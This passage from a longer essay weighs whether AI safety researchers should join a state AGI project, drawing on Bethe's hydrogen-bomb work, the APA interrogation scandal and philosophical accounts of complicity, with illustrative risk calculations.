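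Gelles was in a better position to object because he answered to a law-enforcement agency outside the interrogators' chain of command, while the two advisers depended on the commanders who were asking them for ideas. This lends some support to Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal that staff on a state AGI project should have a way to dissent without going through their managers.

The army psychologist Larry James, who arrived at Guantánamo in January 2003, wrote in *Fixing Hell* (2008) that he had helped to end abuse there. However, Red Cross inspectors who visited in June 2004 reported treatment they considered tantamount to torture. James may still have stopped particular abuses, but outsiders can hardly check this, since most of the evidence comes from psychologists describing their own work.

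### The Hoffman report and the ban

In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations, and the AMA soon adopted a similar rule. The Pentagon responded within weeks by saying it would try to use only psychologists, whose association had said the work was ethical.

Many psychologists were unhappy about this. In a 2008 referendum, 59 per cent of voters wanted to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they were working for the detainees or an independent human rights group. The APA accepted the result as policy but did not make it an enforceable part of its ethics code.

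In 2014 the journalist James Risen published evidence of close contacts between APA officials and the government, and the association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. In his report, published in July 2015, Hoffman concluded that the APA's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines from restricting military psychologists more than the department's own rules did. He thought they mainly wanted to please the department, which employed many psychologists. He found no evidence that they knew about the abuse at the time, but thought they had avoided finding out.

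The people Hoffman criticised dispute this. Several of them, including James and the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, sued him, his law firm and the APA for defamation in 2017. They and other military psychologists argued that he had overlooked policies against abuse that the Pentagon had adopted by 2005. If those policies were strict, guidelines that matched them were not a loophole. They also saw nothing sinister in an association consulting the members who did the work.

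They may be right about the motives, but the legitimation argument does not require bad faith. Even if the task force believed every word it wrote, the Pentagon could still have cited its report when other professions refused.

In August 2015 the APA's council voted 157 to 1, with James dissenting, to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year the general responsible for Guantánamo had ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of work with detainees because of the new rule. The APA had changed military practice, but more than a decade after the worst abuse. President Obama had already ended the CIA's programme by executive order in 2009, and no professional body had forced him to.

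### What AI safety lacks

A safety researcher who wants to refuse a state AGI project has no professional association to support her. She doesn't need a licence to practise, so she can't lose one by joining, and she has no professional code to cite to an employer who pressures her. If a hundred leading researchers refused, officials could give the title "head of safety" to someone from another field, but hospitals can't easily replace anaesthesiologists that way.

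The experience of the medical and psychological bodies shows that a licence alone would not solve this. State boards dismissed or declined to pursue complaints against psychologists who had worked with interrogators, much as medical boards took no action against doctors who took part in executions. A government can also write its own exceptions, as many states did when they passed laws to protect doctors who help with executions. The professional bodies had the most effect when they threatened something members needed, as the anaesthesiologists' board did, or when officials had no other profession to turn to.

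Safety researchers would also find it much harder to agree on a rule. Torture was already illegal, and many doctors thought executions were wrong before anyone asked them to help. A state AGI project might be reckless or might be the least dangerous way to build the technology, and well-informed people disagree about which. Litton (2013) argues in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* that even doctors cannot decide whether to take part without some view of whether the punishment is justified. The AMA avoided that question by appealing to a doctor's job, which plainly does not include killing a healthy prisoner. Safety researchers could not rule out joining on the same grounds, because their job is to make dangerous AI projects safer.

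Gawande's point about patients applies to AI more easily. A researcher inside a classified project would be trying to protect the public, which could not refuse her help or find out who she was. The officials who employed her would decide what to do with her advice. Like the doctors in California, she might spend years monitoring the work without the authority to stop anything.

Congress could give refusal more force without creating a licensed profession. It could require independent safety experts to approve each large training run, as Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would. The experts could then halt the project by withholding approval, much as the two anaesthesiologists halted the Morales execution. Officials would have a strong motive to look for more agreeable experts. California found its anaesthesiologists in two days, even though their professional society had condemned the work.

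## Whether refusal leaves the project to less cautious people

The two anaesthesiologists who withdrew from the Morales execution could stop it because the prison had nobody to replace them. Officials running a state AGI project would usually have a second choice. According to the replacement argument, a researcher who refuses the job leaves it to that person, who will probably be less skilled or less worried about catastrophe. The project still goes ahead, and officials can still announce that it has a head of safety.

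Whoever takes the job will make many decisions that outsiders never see. Suppose a model behaves oddly in a test on a Friday, and the next stage of training is due to start on Monday. A cautious head of safety asks for two more weeks, while someone who thinks the danger is science fiction might dismiss the result as a glitch.

Buck Shlegeris researches how to control AI systems that can't be trusted. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he argues that even at a careless company, ten staff who worry seriously about AI escaping human control are "much better than zero" and could substantially reduce the danger the company poses. He was writing about companies, but if the same is true of governments, the case for joining is strongest at a project that would otherwise have no such people.

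Refusals and resignations can also build on each other. Imagine a safety team of five whose worry about AI, scored out of ten, is 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Each member leaves once her score is 3 or more above the team's average. The average is 5, so the person who scores 9 leaves. That lowers the average to 4, so the person who scores 7 leaves too. The remaining three have an average of 3, so none of them leaves. The team's average worry has fallen from 5 to 3 without anyone changing their mind. A cautious recruit will find nobody like herself on the team and may turn the job down, and the people who stay will probably talk each other into worrying even less.

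### Adding up the effects

A researcher with an offer should compare what happens if she takes the job with what happens if her replacement does:

Net effect of joining = (S − R) − L − W

- S is how much she would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by doing the job.
- R is how much her replacement would reduce it.
- L is the added legitimation harm, meaning the extra risk from making the project look safer and weakening its opponents, beyond what her replacement would cause.
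- W is how much she would have reduced the risk through the outside work she gives up. (If she gives up campaigning, she should count that under L or W, not both.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a little-known researcher would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points if she joined, and that her replacement would reduce it by 0.04 if she refused. The legitimacy she lends the project would increase the risk by 0.03 points, and the outside work she gives up would have reduced it by 0.02. Her joining would therefore reduce the risk by 0.10 − 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 points.

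If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion or so people alive, reducing its probability by one hundredth of a percentage point, or one in ten thousand, would save about 800,000 lives on average. The researcher might never do anything more important. But that reduction is a small difference between larger numbers that nobody can measure.

Now suppose the recruit is famous and her legitimation harm is 0.10. If everything else stays the same, joining does a net harm of 0.06. But fame may also give her more influence inside, since officials who hired her for her reputation would be embarrassed if she resigned. She would have to reduce the risk by 0.16 points to break even, and if she reduced it by 0.20, joining would do more good than harm.

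| Recruit | S | R | L | W | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little known | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Famous, with no extra influence | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Famous, with twice the influence | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.04 |

A famous researcher's outside work is probably worth more too. If she gives up work worth 0.05 instead of 0.02, the gain in the last row shrinks to 0.01. So her fame doesn't settle whether she should join, and she also needs to know whether officials would act on her advice or only want her name.

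### Who would take the job instead

People often use the replacement argument to excuse harmful work, such as making weapons that someone else would make anyway. That excuse is stronger when the replacement would do the work well. But a safety job is supposed to do good, so a good replacement is a reason to turn it down. If the little-known researcher's replacement would reduce the risk by 0.09 points, she would reduce it by only 0.01 points more, and her joining would do a net harm of 0.04 points.

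If nobody else would take the job and the project would go ahead anyway, R is zero and joining does a net good of 0.05. Some replacements would be worse than leaving the job unfilled. Someone who certifies dangerous models as safe might increase the risk by 0.04 points, and keeping him out would bring the net gain from joining to 0.09. The replacement argument is most persuasive in this case, but it depends on the next candidate being bad at the job, which the researcher may not know.

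Safety teams at leading AI companies have far more applicants than places, so their second choices may be nearly as good as their first. A secret state project might have far fewer candidates, because many good researchers are foreign or wouldn't accept constant monitoring. If a researcher joins and the person who would have had her job does useful safety work elsewhere, that would partly make up for the outside work she gives up.

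### Whether the job has any power

If officials ignore whoever holds the job, neither she nor her replacement reduces the risk. Only the two harms of joining remain in the formula, for a net harm of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, describes insiders changing a company policy. OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring how dangerous its models are. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model at the "Critical" level, which included models that could help someone create a disease capable of killing millions. One senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release models at the top two levels unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI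 made the promise.

A less cautious employee might have said nothing. But several people spoke up, so OpenAI might have made the same promise without Saunders, and it is hard to say how much credit he deserves. The promise was also limited, because the chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the safety group that advised him. Saunders eventually lost confidence in the company's leaders and resigned.

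Readers of *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much ten worried employees could do. One reader thought that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder, so people with little standing would struggle to get any adopted. He thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten ordinary AGI safety researchers probably wouldn't. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need political skill that is rare in the field. A researcher who is very good at finding flaws in models but ineffective in meetings should therefore expect S to be smaller than her papers suggest.

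### Motivated reasoning

The researcher has to estimate her own usefulness, and she has a stake in the answer because the job may come with a good salary, interesting colleagues and access to models that nobody outside can study. If she thinks she would reduce the risk by 0.10 points but the true figure is 0.08, joining does a net harm of 0.01 instead of a net good of 0.01. Most people could easily overrate themselves by that much.

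Researchers' honest mistakes can also predictably skew who joins. Suppose twenty researchers consider the same kind of job, which would do slight net harm whoever took it. Some overestimate the benefits and others underestimate them, but only the first group accepts. The project then fills with people who are too optimistic about joining it, even though the twenty had no bias on average.

Saunders distrusts such calculations because the person doing them may misunderstand the world or may have absorbed the opinions of the people around her. He prefers rules that limit the damage if she is wrong. For decisions that impose serious risks on others, he suggests that benefits 1.1 times the harms are not enough, but that ten times might be enough. The little-known researcher's benefit of 0.06 is only 1.2 times her harms of 0.05.

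He proposed this margin for companies deciding whether to do something dangerous. It may be too strict for someone choosing a job, because it treats doing nothing as safe, and turning down an important post can leave it to a careless person. People who refuse can also deceive themselves. A researcher whose friends all despise the project keeps those friends by turning it down, and she may mistake her relief for a moral judgement. She could ask someone who gains nothing either way to estimate the four numbers before she sees the salary.

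### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that calculations like this could leave out something important even if the numbers were right. His half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) criticizes utilitarianism, the view that we should always do what has the best consequences overall. In one of his examples, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family, especially the children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

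George says he can't accept the job because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would pursue the research much more zealously. He admits that he is offering George the job partly because the rival alarms him.

Williams said utilitarians must tell George to take the job and must think the answer obvious, but he disagreed with them. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what his rival does after he refuses as he would be for doing it himself. His deepest convictions count for very little, because he has to set them aside whenever someone worse is waiting to take his place. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what a person does and what he most cares about.

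One objection is that other people could die if George refuses the job to keep his integrity. If the rival's zeal produces a deadlier weapon, its victims might have preferred George to take the job despite his scruples. Williams did not claim that integrity always comes first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but that the answer was not obvious.

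A safety researcher would help the world by doing her job well, and she might spend her days on the research she cares about most, whereas George would help by working slowly. Williams's objection therefore gives her less reason to refuse than it gives George. The objection is stronger for a researcher who has spent ten years campaigning against the race to AGI and would now be helping a government win it.

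The older chemist also knows exactly who would get the job and how that person would behave. Hardly any researcher with a real job offer knows this, and an official who tells them the alternative candidate is much worse is usually trying to recruit them.

### Refusing together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons and says someone else would have done so anyway. He compared this excuse with others that sound similar. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes one baked bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit says he has harmed nobody. But each bowl holds a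 hundred beans, and the villagers go just as hungry as before.

Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Safety researchers can apply this reasoning to the legitimacy they lend a project. If a hundred recruits together add 3 percentage points of risk by making a project look safe, each adds 0.03 percentage points on average, even though no opinion poll could detect one recruit's effect.

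A scientist who refuses a job may change nothing, because someone else may take it, whereas a bandit in Glover's example who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the bowls. Glover thought the scientist should still consider side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. If there are none, someone who still objects to taking the job needs a principle such as Alexander Solzhenitsyn's, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover was wary of this principle because following it can mean putting a clean conscience ahead of what happens to other people.

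The side effects could be large if many researchers refused together. Suppose twenty of them are in the position of the little-known recruit, and each would do a net good of 0.01 points by joining. If the effects add up, the twenty would reduce the risk by 0.2 points. Suppose also that the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if they join, and therefore a 10.2 per cent chance if they all refuse and it goes ahead anyway. But their refusal might persuade legislators to cancel the project. If cancelling it removed the risk completely, refusing together would be better if it had more than about a 2 per cent chance of getting the project cancelled.

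Cancelling the project might only mean that a rival country builds AGI instead. If the rival's project carried a 9 per cent risk, the refusal would need about a 17 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. So people who expect a rival to build AGI just as dangerously have much less reason to organise a boycott.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AGI companies, thinks that researchers too often treat joining as a purely individual decision. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he says that if 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, stopped recommending jobs at these companies, he thinks a whole community would realise that it might need to start restricting the companies' work. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. That makes sense if legitimation does more harm than a bad safety team, but if it doesn't, other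 people will suffer from the less talented researchers' mistakes. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that such a job could be the best next step for some of its readers.

A researcher can't bring about a mass refusal alone. If the other nineteen join, her refusal leaves the world 0.01 points worse off and doesn't cancel the project. She could instead promise to refuse only if, say, fifteen of the twenty make the same promise, which avoids that loss if too few do.

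A boycott by safety researchers would be unlikely to leave a state project short of staff. The Star Wars programme had plenty of applicants despite the physicists' pledge. Safety researchers are also rarely the people a government needs to build AGI. If they all refused, the engineers could carry on without a safety team, and the project would be more dangerous. The boycott would have to work by alarming legislators, unless engineers joined it or the law required safety experts to approve the work.

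### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 Edward Teller was recruiting scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. He recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he first asked Enrico Fermi, who hoped the bomb would not work and said he would not work on it. Teller said he then "went to the next man, Hans Bethe," a physicist who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War.

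Bethe refused as well. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalled telling the government's scientific advisers that month that the bomb should not be built. After President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, Bethe (1950) argued in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that Americans objected mainly to the Soviet Union's methods and would undermine their own cause by resorting to mass slaughter.

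By that summer Bethe was working on the bomb. He testified in 1954 that he had joined mainly in the hope of proving such a weapon impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). That would have protected the United States better than having one, since no enemy could have built it either. A physicist more eager to build the bomb would not have joined for that reason. Fermi did not stay away from the project for long either. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed later in 1950 that Teller's original design would not work.

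Bethe had joined the project hoping to prove that the hydrogen bomb was impossible, but in the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design that would probably work. Bethe told the historian Richard Rhodes, in the museum's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, that he then thought the Soviets could build the bomb too and probably would, so it was better for the United States to do it first. The Korean War had also influenced him. He stayed to help build the bomb, and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953 leading a theoretical group.

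Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans* quotes Bethe as saying in 1968, "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." He said this had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

He was probably right that others would have built the bomb without him. In 1993 he said that his work had not been critical to the project's success, and joked that his main contribution was telling the engineers that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, not 2.5. The argument that he was replaceable may have excused him from blame for the bomb, but it also removed most of his reason for working on it, because if others would have built it just as well and just as soon, his joining did little to help the United States get it first.

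Bethe's reputation may have been more useful than his calculations. In June 1951 Robert Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi, who had both advised against a crash programme, attended a meeting on the new design. Bethe said in 1982 that Teller had asked him to present it because they would find it more convincing coming from him. (In another account he remembered Teller giving the main presentation.) The physics was sound, so the design deserved the credibility Bethe lent it, and his listeners might well have accepted it from Teller. But Teller evidently valued a former opponent's support.

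Bethe never came to think the bomb was a good thing. In 1954 he called its development a calamity, though he had cooperated as well as he could once the decision was made. In 1983, according to Briggle, he said it had been unnecessary. When asked that year whether it was justified to join immoral research because others would do it anyway, he said it was not, but that a scientist who refused was only looking after his own conscience, and that "my refusal does not save the world."

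Bethe also did not want scientists to refuse as a group during the Cold War. He thought this would make them a political body answerable only to itself, when elected representatives should decide which weapons to build. He also believed that scientists earned "the right to be heard" about weapons by working on them. He was heard himself, joining President Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957 and helping bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But he had already led a division of the Manhattan Project, so presidents would probably have listened to him even if he had never worked on the hydrogen bomb.

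In 1995, aged 88, Hans Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop work on new nuclear weapons. Garwin and Gottfried quote his statement that "individual scientists can still influence this process by withholding their skills". The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the appeal, the first time in its fifty years that it had asked scientists to stop such work. The Federation's *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reported that, according to observers, scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of colleagues, because asking colleagues to stop implies criticism of those who don't.

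Bethe made this appeal after the Cold War had ended, when he thought further nuclear weapons were unnecessary. He had worked on the hydrogen bomb because he expected the Soviets to build one, and Andrei Sakharov's memoirs later strengthened Bethe's belief that they would have done so whatever the Americans did. A safety researcher who wants to reason as Bethe did in 1951 needs similarly good grounds for thinking that a rival government will build AGI. Saunders recommends checking this with people who track what China is actually building, because a country can otherwise race against a rival program that does not exist.

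## Responsibility for what one's name supports

If Bethe was right that "others would do it anyway" is no justification, a researcher may be complicit even if she makes a state AGI project safer than her replacement would have. That is, she may share responsibility for a wrong that other people carry out.

Three invented researchers can help test this. Ana designs tests that measure how dangerous the project's models are, and few outsiders have heard of her. Ben sits on the advisory board, which meets four times a year. He does no technical work, but the project's press releases name him. Chloe makes the models more capable. All three joined freely and know the dangers.

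Chloe, Ana and Ben can be complicit only if the government is being reckless. If it is, Chloe is the obvious suspect. Ana and Ben both want to prevent a catastrophe, and the only harm they do is making the project more credible.

### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) about harms that large groups cause together. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, he starts from two things most people believe. One is that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and the other is that they are accountable only if they could have controlled whether it happened. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so the city would still have burned if any one crew had not taken part. If both beliefs were true, hardly anyone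 who bombed Dresden would be accountable for it.

Kutz concluded that the beliefs are wrong. Each airman is accountable for what the group did because he intended to do his part in it, however little difference he made. A shopkeeper who sold the crews cigarettes had no such intention.

On this view, Chloe is accountable even if another engineer would have made the same improvements. So is Ana, because testing models is part of building them, and she intends to do that part. A mechanic who checks a bomber's brakes is still helping to bomb Dresden. The comparison is harsh on Ana, since brake checks do nothing for the people of Dresden and her tests may protect the public. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, points out that Kutz thinks people should respond differently to a participant who would prefer parts of the shared project not to happen. They should therefore be gentler in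 what they say to Ana, but she is still a participant.

Ben is a harder case because he isn't helping to build anything. If he sees himself as an outside critic whom the project consults, he may not intend to play a part in it. But if he took the seat knowing that officials wanted to use his name to win over Congress, lending his name is his part. Kutz similarly judged that the government lawyers who approved harsh interrogation methods after 2001 were complicit because their memos gave officials encouragement and legal cover, even though the abuse might well have gone ahead without the memos.

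*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a rival account, in which a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on her organisation's principles. This could be awkward for Ana, because if the project's leaders decide how much risk counts as "safe", doing her job well means applying their standard. The psychologists' task force in 2005 similarly left the definition of torture to American law.

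### Contributing through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argued that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. If I pay a hitman to kill someone, he is the killer and I am an accomplice, because I contributed to the death through him. If I try to help and my help has no effect, I may have done something wrong, but I am not an accomplice.

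Kutz's and Gardner's views lead to different conclusions about a New Zealand burglary. A man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch outside it without telling them, but he apparently arrived too late. Kutz thought Larkin would have been complicit if he had arrived in time, even if the burglars never needed a warning. On Gardner's account, a lookout who has no effect on the burglary has only tried to help.

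If nobody in Congress reads the press releases, Ben is in the lookout's position. Kutz would consider him complicit as long as he meant to do his part, but Gardner would not. Now suppose a senator mentions Ben when she explains her vote, but would have found another excuse if he hadn't joined the project. Gardner would still count this as a contribution, just as I help a burglar by lending him tools he uses, even if he could have got in some other way.

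Whether Ana's work contributes to officials' recklessness depends on what they do with her results. It does if they cite a model's passing result to justify a larger and more dangerous one, but not if they delay the next stage of training when a model fails her tests. Carlsmith suggests that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever it is doing. He adds that her own work can counteract this enough to outweigh it, which has to be checked case by case.

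Gardner also discusses the arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer wants to subtract the sales his competitors would have made from his own and get zero. Gardner replies that the dealer has to answer for his own sales, and can justify them by pointing to his competitors' sales only if he went into business to prevent those, which hardly any arms dealer did. Ana can therefore use the replacement argument only if keeping out someone careless was one of her reasons for joining. If she took the job for the salary and thought of her replacement two years later, the public may be just as safe, but she has not justified what she did.

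Refusing does not guarantee innocence either. Gardner thinks that preventing wrongs is everybody's business, so failing to prevent one can make a person an accomplice to it. This is fairly rare, because people can usually control their own conduct much better than anyone else's. But if only Ana could have stopped a disastrous training run, and she turned down the job to avoid being involved in wrongdoing, she might be complicit in the disaster.

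### Complicity as a matter of degree

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wanted to know how complicit aid workers are when they deal with warlords to reach starving people. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017), a summary of their resulting book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that helps cause it or could have done so. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. People who merely associate with wrongdoers, without affecting what the wrongdoers do, are not complicit.

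*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the accomplice acted and how much she knew. Badness is how serious the wrongdoer's wrong is. Contribution depends mostly on how essential the accomplice's help was, how close it came to the wrong and whether she could undo it. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

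To take an invented example, suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, the project's recklessness has a badness of 0.5, and all three researchers have a responsibility of 1. Ana's contribution is 0.2 and her shared purpose is 0.1, so her blame is (0.5 × 0.2) + 0.1 = 0.2. Ben's shared purpose is also 0.1, but his contribution is 0.4 because few other people could supply such a reassuring name, so his blame is (0.5 × 0.4) + 0.1 = 0.3. Chloe's contribution is 0.8 and her shared purpose is 0.6, so her blame is (0.5 × 0.8) + 0.6 = 1.0.

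| Researcher | Does she or he knowingly take part? | Does she or he contribute causally? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who designs tests | Yes | Only if her results or her presence help the project go ahead | 0.2 |
| Ben, who lends his name | Yes, if he knows why officials want it | Only if somebody relies on his name | 0.3 |
| Chloe, who improves the models | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |

Ben does much less work than Ana but may still be more to blame. If the law forbade any large training run without tests like Ana's, however, her contribution would be essential and she might be more to blame than he is.

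If Ben did not share the government's purpose at all, his score would fall only to 0.2, so good intentions would reduce his blame but not remove it. Compulsion would remove it, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, whose responsibility is 0, which makes both halves of the formula 0.

The formula also counts help that turned out to be unnecessary but might have been needed. The guide's example is a backup assassin, who is needed only if the first assassin misses. If Congress funds the project by a margin of forty votes, Ben's name was not needed, but it could have decided a closer vote. Lepora and Goodin would therefore blame him somewhat even where Gardner would not call him an accomplice.

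At the other end of the scale, Chloe may be a principal rather than an accomplice. The guide treats a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to the harm others do with it, but treats consultants who customise and install a tracking system for an oppressive regime as principals. If Chloe helps to plan the project, her role is closer to that of the consultants.

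An accomplice can be to blame for her contribution even if she was right to make it. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, illustrate this with doctors at fertility clinics that push expensive extra treatments of little proven value. A doctor who knowingly goes along with this is always blameworthy to some extent, but whether she is blameworthy overall depends on what she does about it. She might challenge the clinic, reduce her own part, or at least state her role openly and try to justify it.

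Gardner thinks we sometimes have to ask whether a person had good enough reasons before we can call her an accomplice. If Ana was right to join, he might say that she is not complicit, whereas Lepora and Goodin would say that she is complicit but justified. Their view fits the safety researcher better because it gives her a reason to keep checking whether her involvement is still justified.

### Arendt on support and the lesser evil

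The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany in 1933, had little patience with such answers in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). After the war, she heard former officials explain that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things, while people who left had thought only of their own precious souls.

Arendt replied that no leader can accomplish anything, good or bad, without help. A child obeys, but an adult who says he obeyed a government actually supported it. She concluded that we should ask him why he supported it, whatever he privately thought. She invited her readers to imagine what would happen to a dictatorship if enough people withheld their support, even without rebelling. Some officials said they had been mere cogs and that somebody else would have done the same. She accepted this as a description of how bureaucracies work, but thought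 a court could still ask a man why he became a cog or remained one.

Arendt also distrusted the argument for choosing the lesser of two evils. "Those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil," she wrote. The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and at each step people went along because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She thought the regime deliberately used this reasoning to accustom officials to evil.

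In a milder case, Ana might sign off a model with one unexplained test result in her first year, because a careless replacement would sign off a model with five. The next year she signs off one with three. Each decision looks reasonable compared with what the replacement would do, and she may not notice that she would have resigned over the second model if she had seen it first.

Arendt's argument does not transfer easily to a democracy, and she warned that most of it "applies to totalitarianism". In Nazi Germany every job of any public significance, even in sports journalism, required people to accept the regime's principles, so only those who left public life altogether could stay out of its crimes. A constitutional government has to allow an opposition, so an American can work for a federal department and vote against the president who runs it. Joining an AGI project makes Ana a supporter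 of that project, but not of everything else the government does.

People who refuse to join also have less excuse for inaction in a democracy. Arendt excused those who withdrew under Hitler on the grounds that they were powerless, since she thought political responsibility requires at least some power. A researcher who turns down a state AGI project can still testify, publish and campaign, so she can't claim to have been powerless if she does none of these.

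Luban tested Arendt's argument on two lawyers who worked for the Nazi government. He compared only the dilemma of whether to stay in government, and stressed that today's governments are not morally equivalent to Hitler's. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of their citizenship, and fought to narrow the definition of a Jew. Helmuth James von Moltke advised military intelligence on international law, opposed war crimes in meetings where he was sometimes outnumbered twenty-five to one, and died as a member of the resistance.

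Luban concluded that Arendt was too sweeping, since both men saved lives and neither lost his moral judgement. But he thought an official can justify staying only while she keeps trying to do some concrete good and has enough allies to succeed. Lösener held his job for ten years, but the legal victories he described came mostly in the early ones, and Luban wondered what he was doing the rest of the time. Luban also did not think Lösener's good work cancelled out the drafting, since both had real effects.

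Moltke's position was closer to Ana's. Luban found that Moltke had contributed to no wrongdoing, with one possible exception: outsiders who knew only that a respectable man from a famous family worked for the regime may have found it easier to think the regime was normal. Luban thought the good Moltke did far outweighed this. Ana can say something similar if her tests change what the project does. If officials ignore the advisory board, Ben has done no good that could outweigh the credibility he lends.

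### Other people's false conclusions

Ana and Ben can protest that they never said the project was safe. If a senator sees Ben's name in a press release and decides that the danger must be under control, the senator has reasoned badly. He is responsible for his own judgment, and he has staff who could help him check it or could have asked Ben himself.

They have a point, because nobody can be responsible for every false conclusion that other people draw. A doctor who finds that a vaccine has a rare side effect should publish the finding, even though she knows some readers will wrongly decide to avoid the vaccine.

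But somebody else's mistake can't be enough to excuse Ben, since accomplices always work through other people's decisions. A man who pays a hitman is to blame even though the hitman chose to kill. In Stanbury and colleagues' account of Lepora and Goodin, an accomplice must know what part her actions play, or be culpably ignorant of it. Ben can read the press releases, and he should wonder why officials keep mentioning him.

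A retired surgeon might let a private clinic put his photograph on its brochure. He never claims to have inspected the clinic, but patients assume that he has. Most people would think he owed them a correction, and he could make one by asking the clinic to remove the photograph. The doctor with the vaccine data, by contrast, could have prevented the misunderstanding only by hiding information people needed. A person is much more to blame for a foreseeable misunderstanding if she could easily have prevented it.

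By this test Ben has to speak up. He could say publicly what he thinks of the project or ask officials to stop using his name, and if they kept using it anyway, most of the blame would pass to them. Ana has fewer options. Officials may never name her, but they can boast of a hundred safety staff, and secrecy rules may stop her from explaining what those staff think. But she knew about the rules when she signed, so she should have counted the false impression as a reason against joining.

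Doctors in Australia's immigration detention centres face much the same charge. *Medical advocacy in the face of Australian immigration practices* reports that some authors think health services there provide "a veneer of respectability" that makes abuses easier, and that others call for a boycott. The doctors cannot easily withdraw that respectability without also withdrawing care. Their best defence is that sick detainees need them, which weakens whenever the authorities overrule their medical advice.

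### Complicity in a risk

The project might never hurt anyone. If it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that Ana and Ben will not have contributed to one. It may seem odd to call them complicit in something that didn't happen.

A man who drives home drunk past a school does wrong even if he hits nobody, because he exposes the children to a danger he had no right to impose. A friend who handed him the car keys shares the blame. In the same way, Ben can be complicit in a reckless project as soon as it starts to endanger people. Even on Gardner's account, he need only have contributed to the reckless act, for example by helping the project get funding.

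Some people think that a risk wrongs nobody unless it leads to harm, since those who escape are no worse off. On that view, Ben won't find out whether he was complicit until the project succeeds or fails, and the worst kind of failure would leave nobody alive to blame him. The view is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to accept a seat on the board.

Many risks are acceptable, such as the slight danger a bus company poses to everyone on the road, because the company takes care and the same people benefit from the buses and have some say over the rules. An elected legislature can give its own citizens a say over an AGI project, but it can't give one to the roughly 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States and would share the danger of an American project. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.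 He thinks that ideally no single government would be either, but he is less sure that this is achievable if anyone builds superintelligence.

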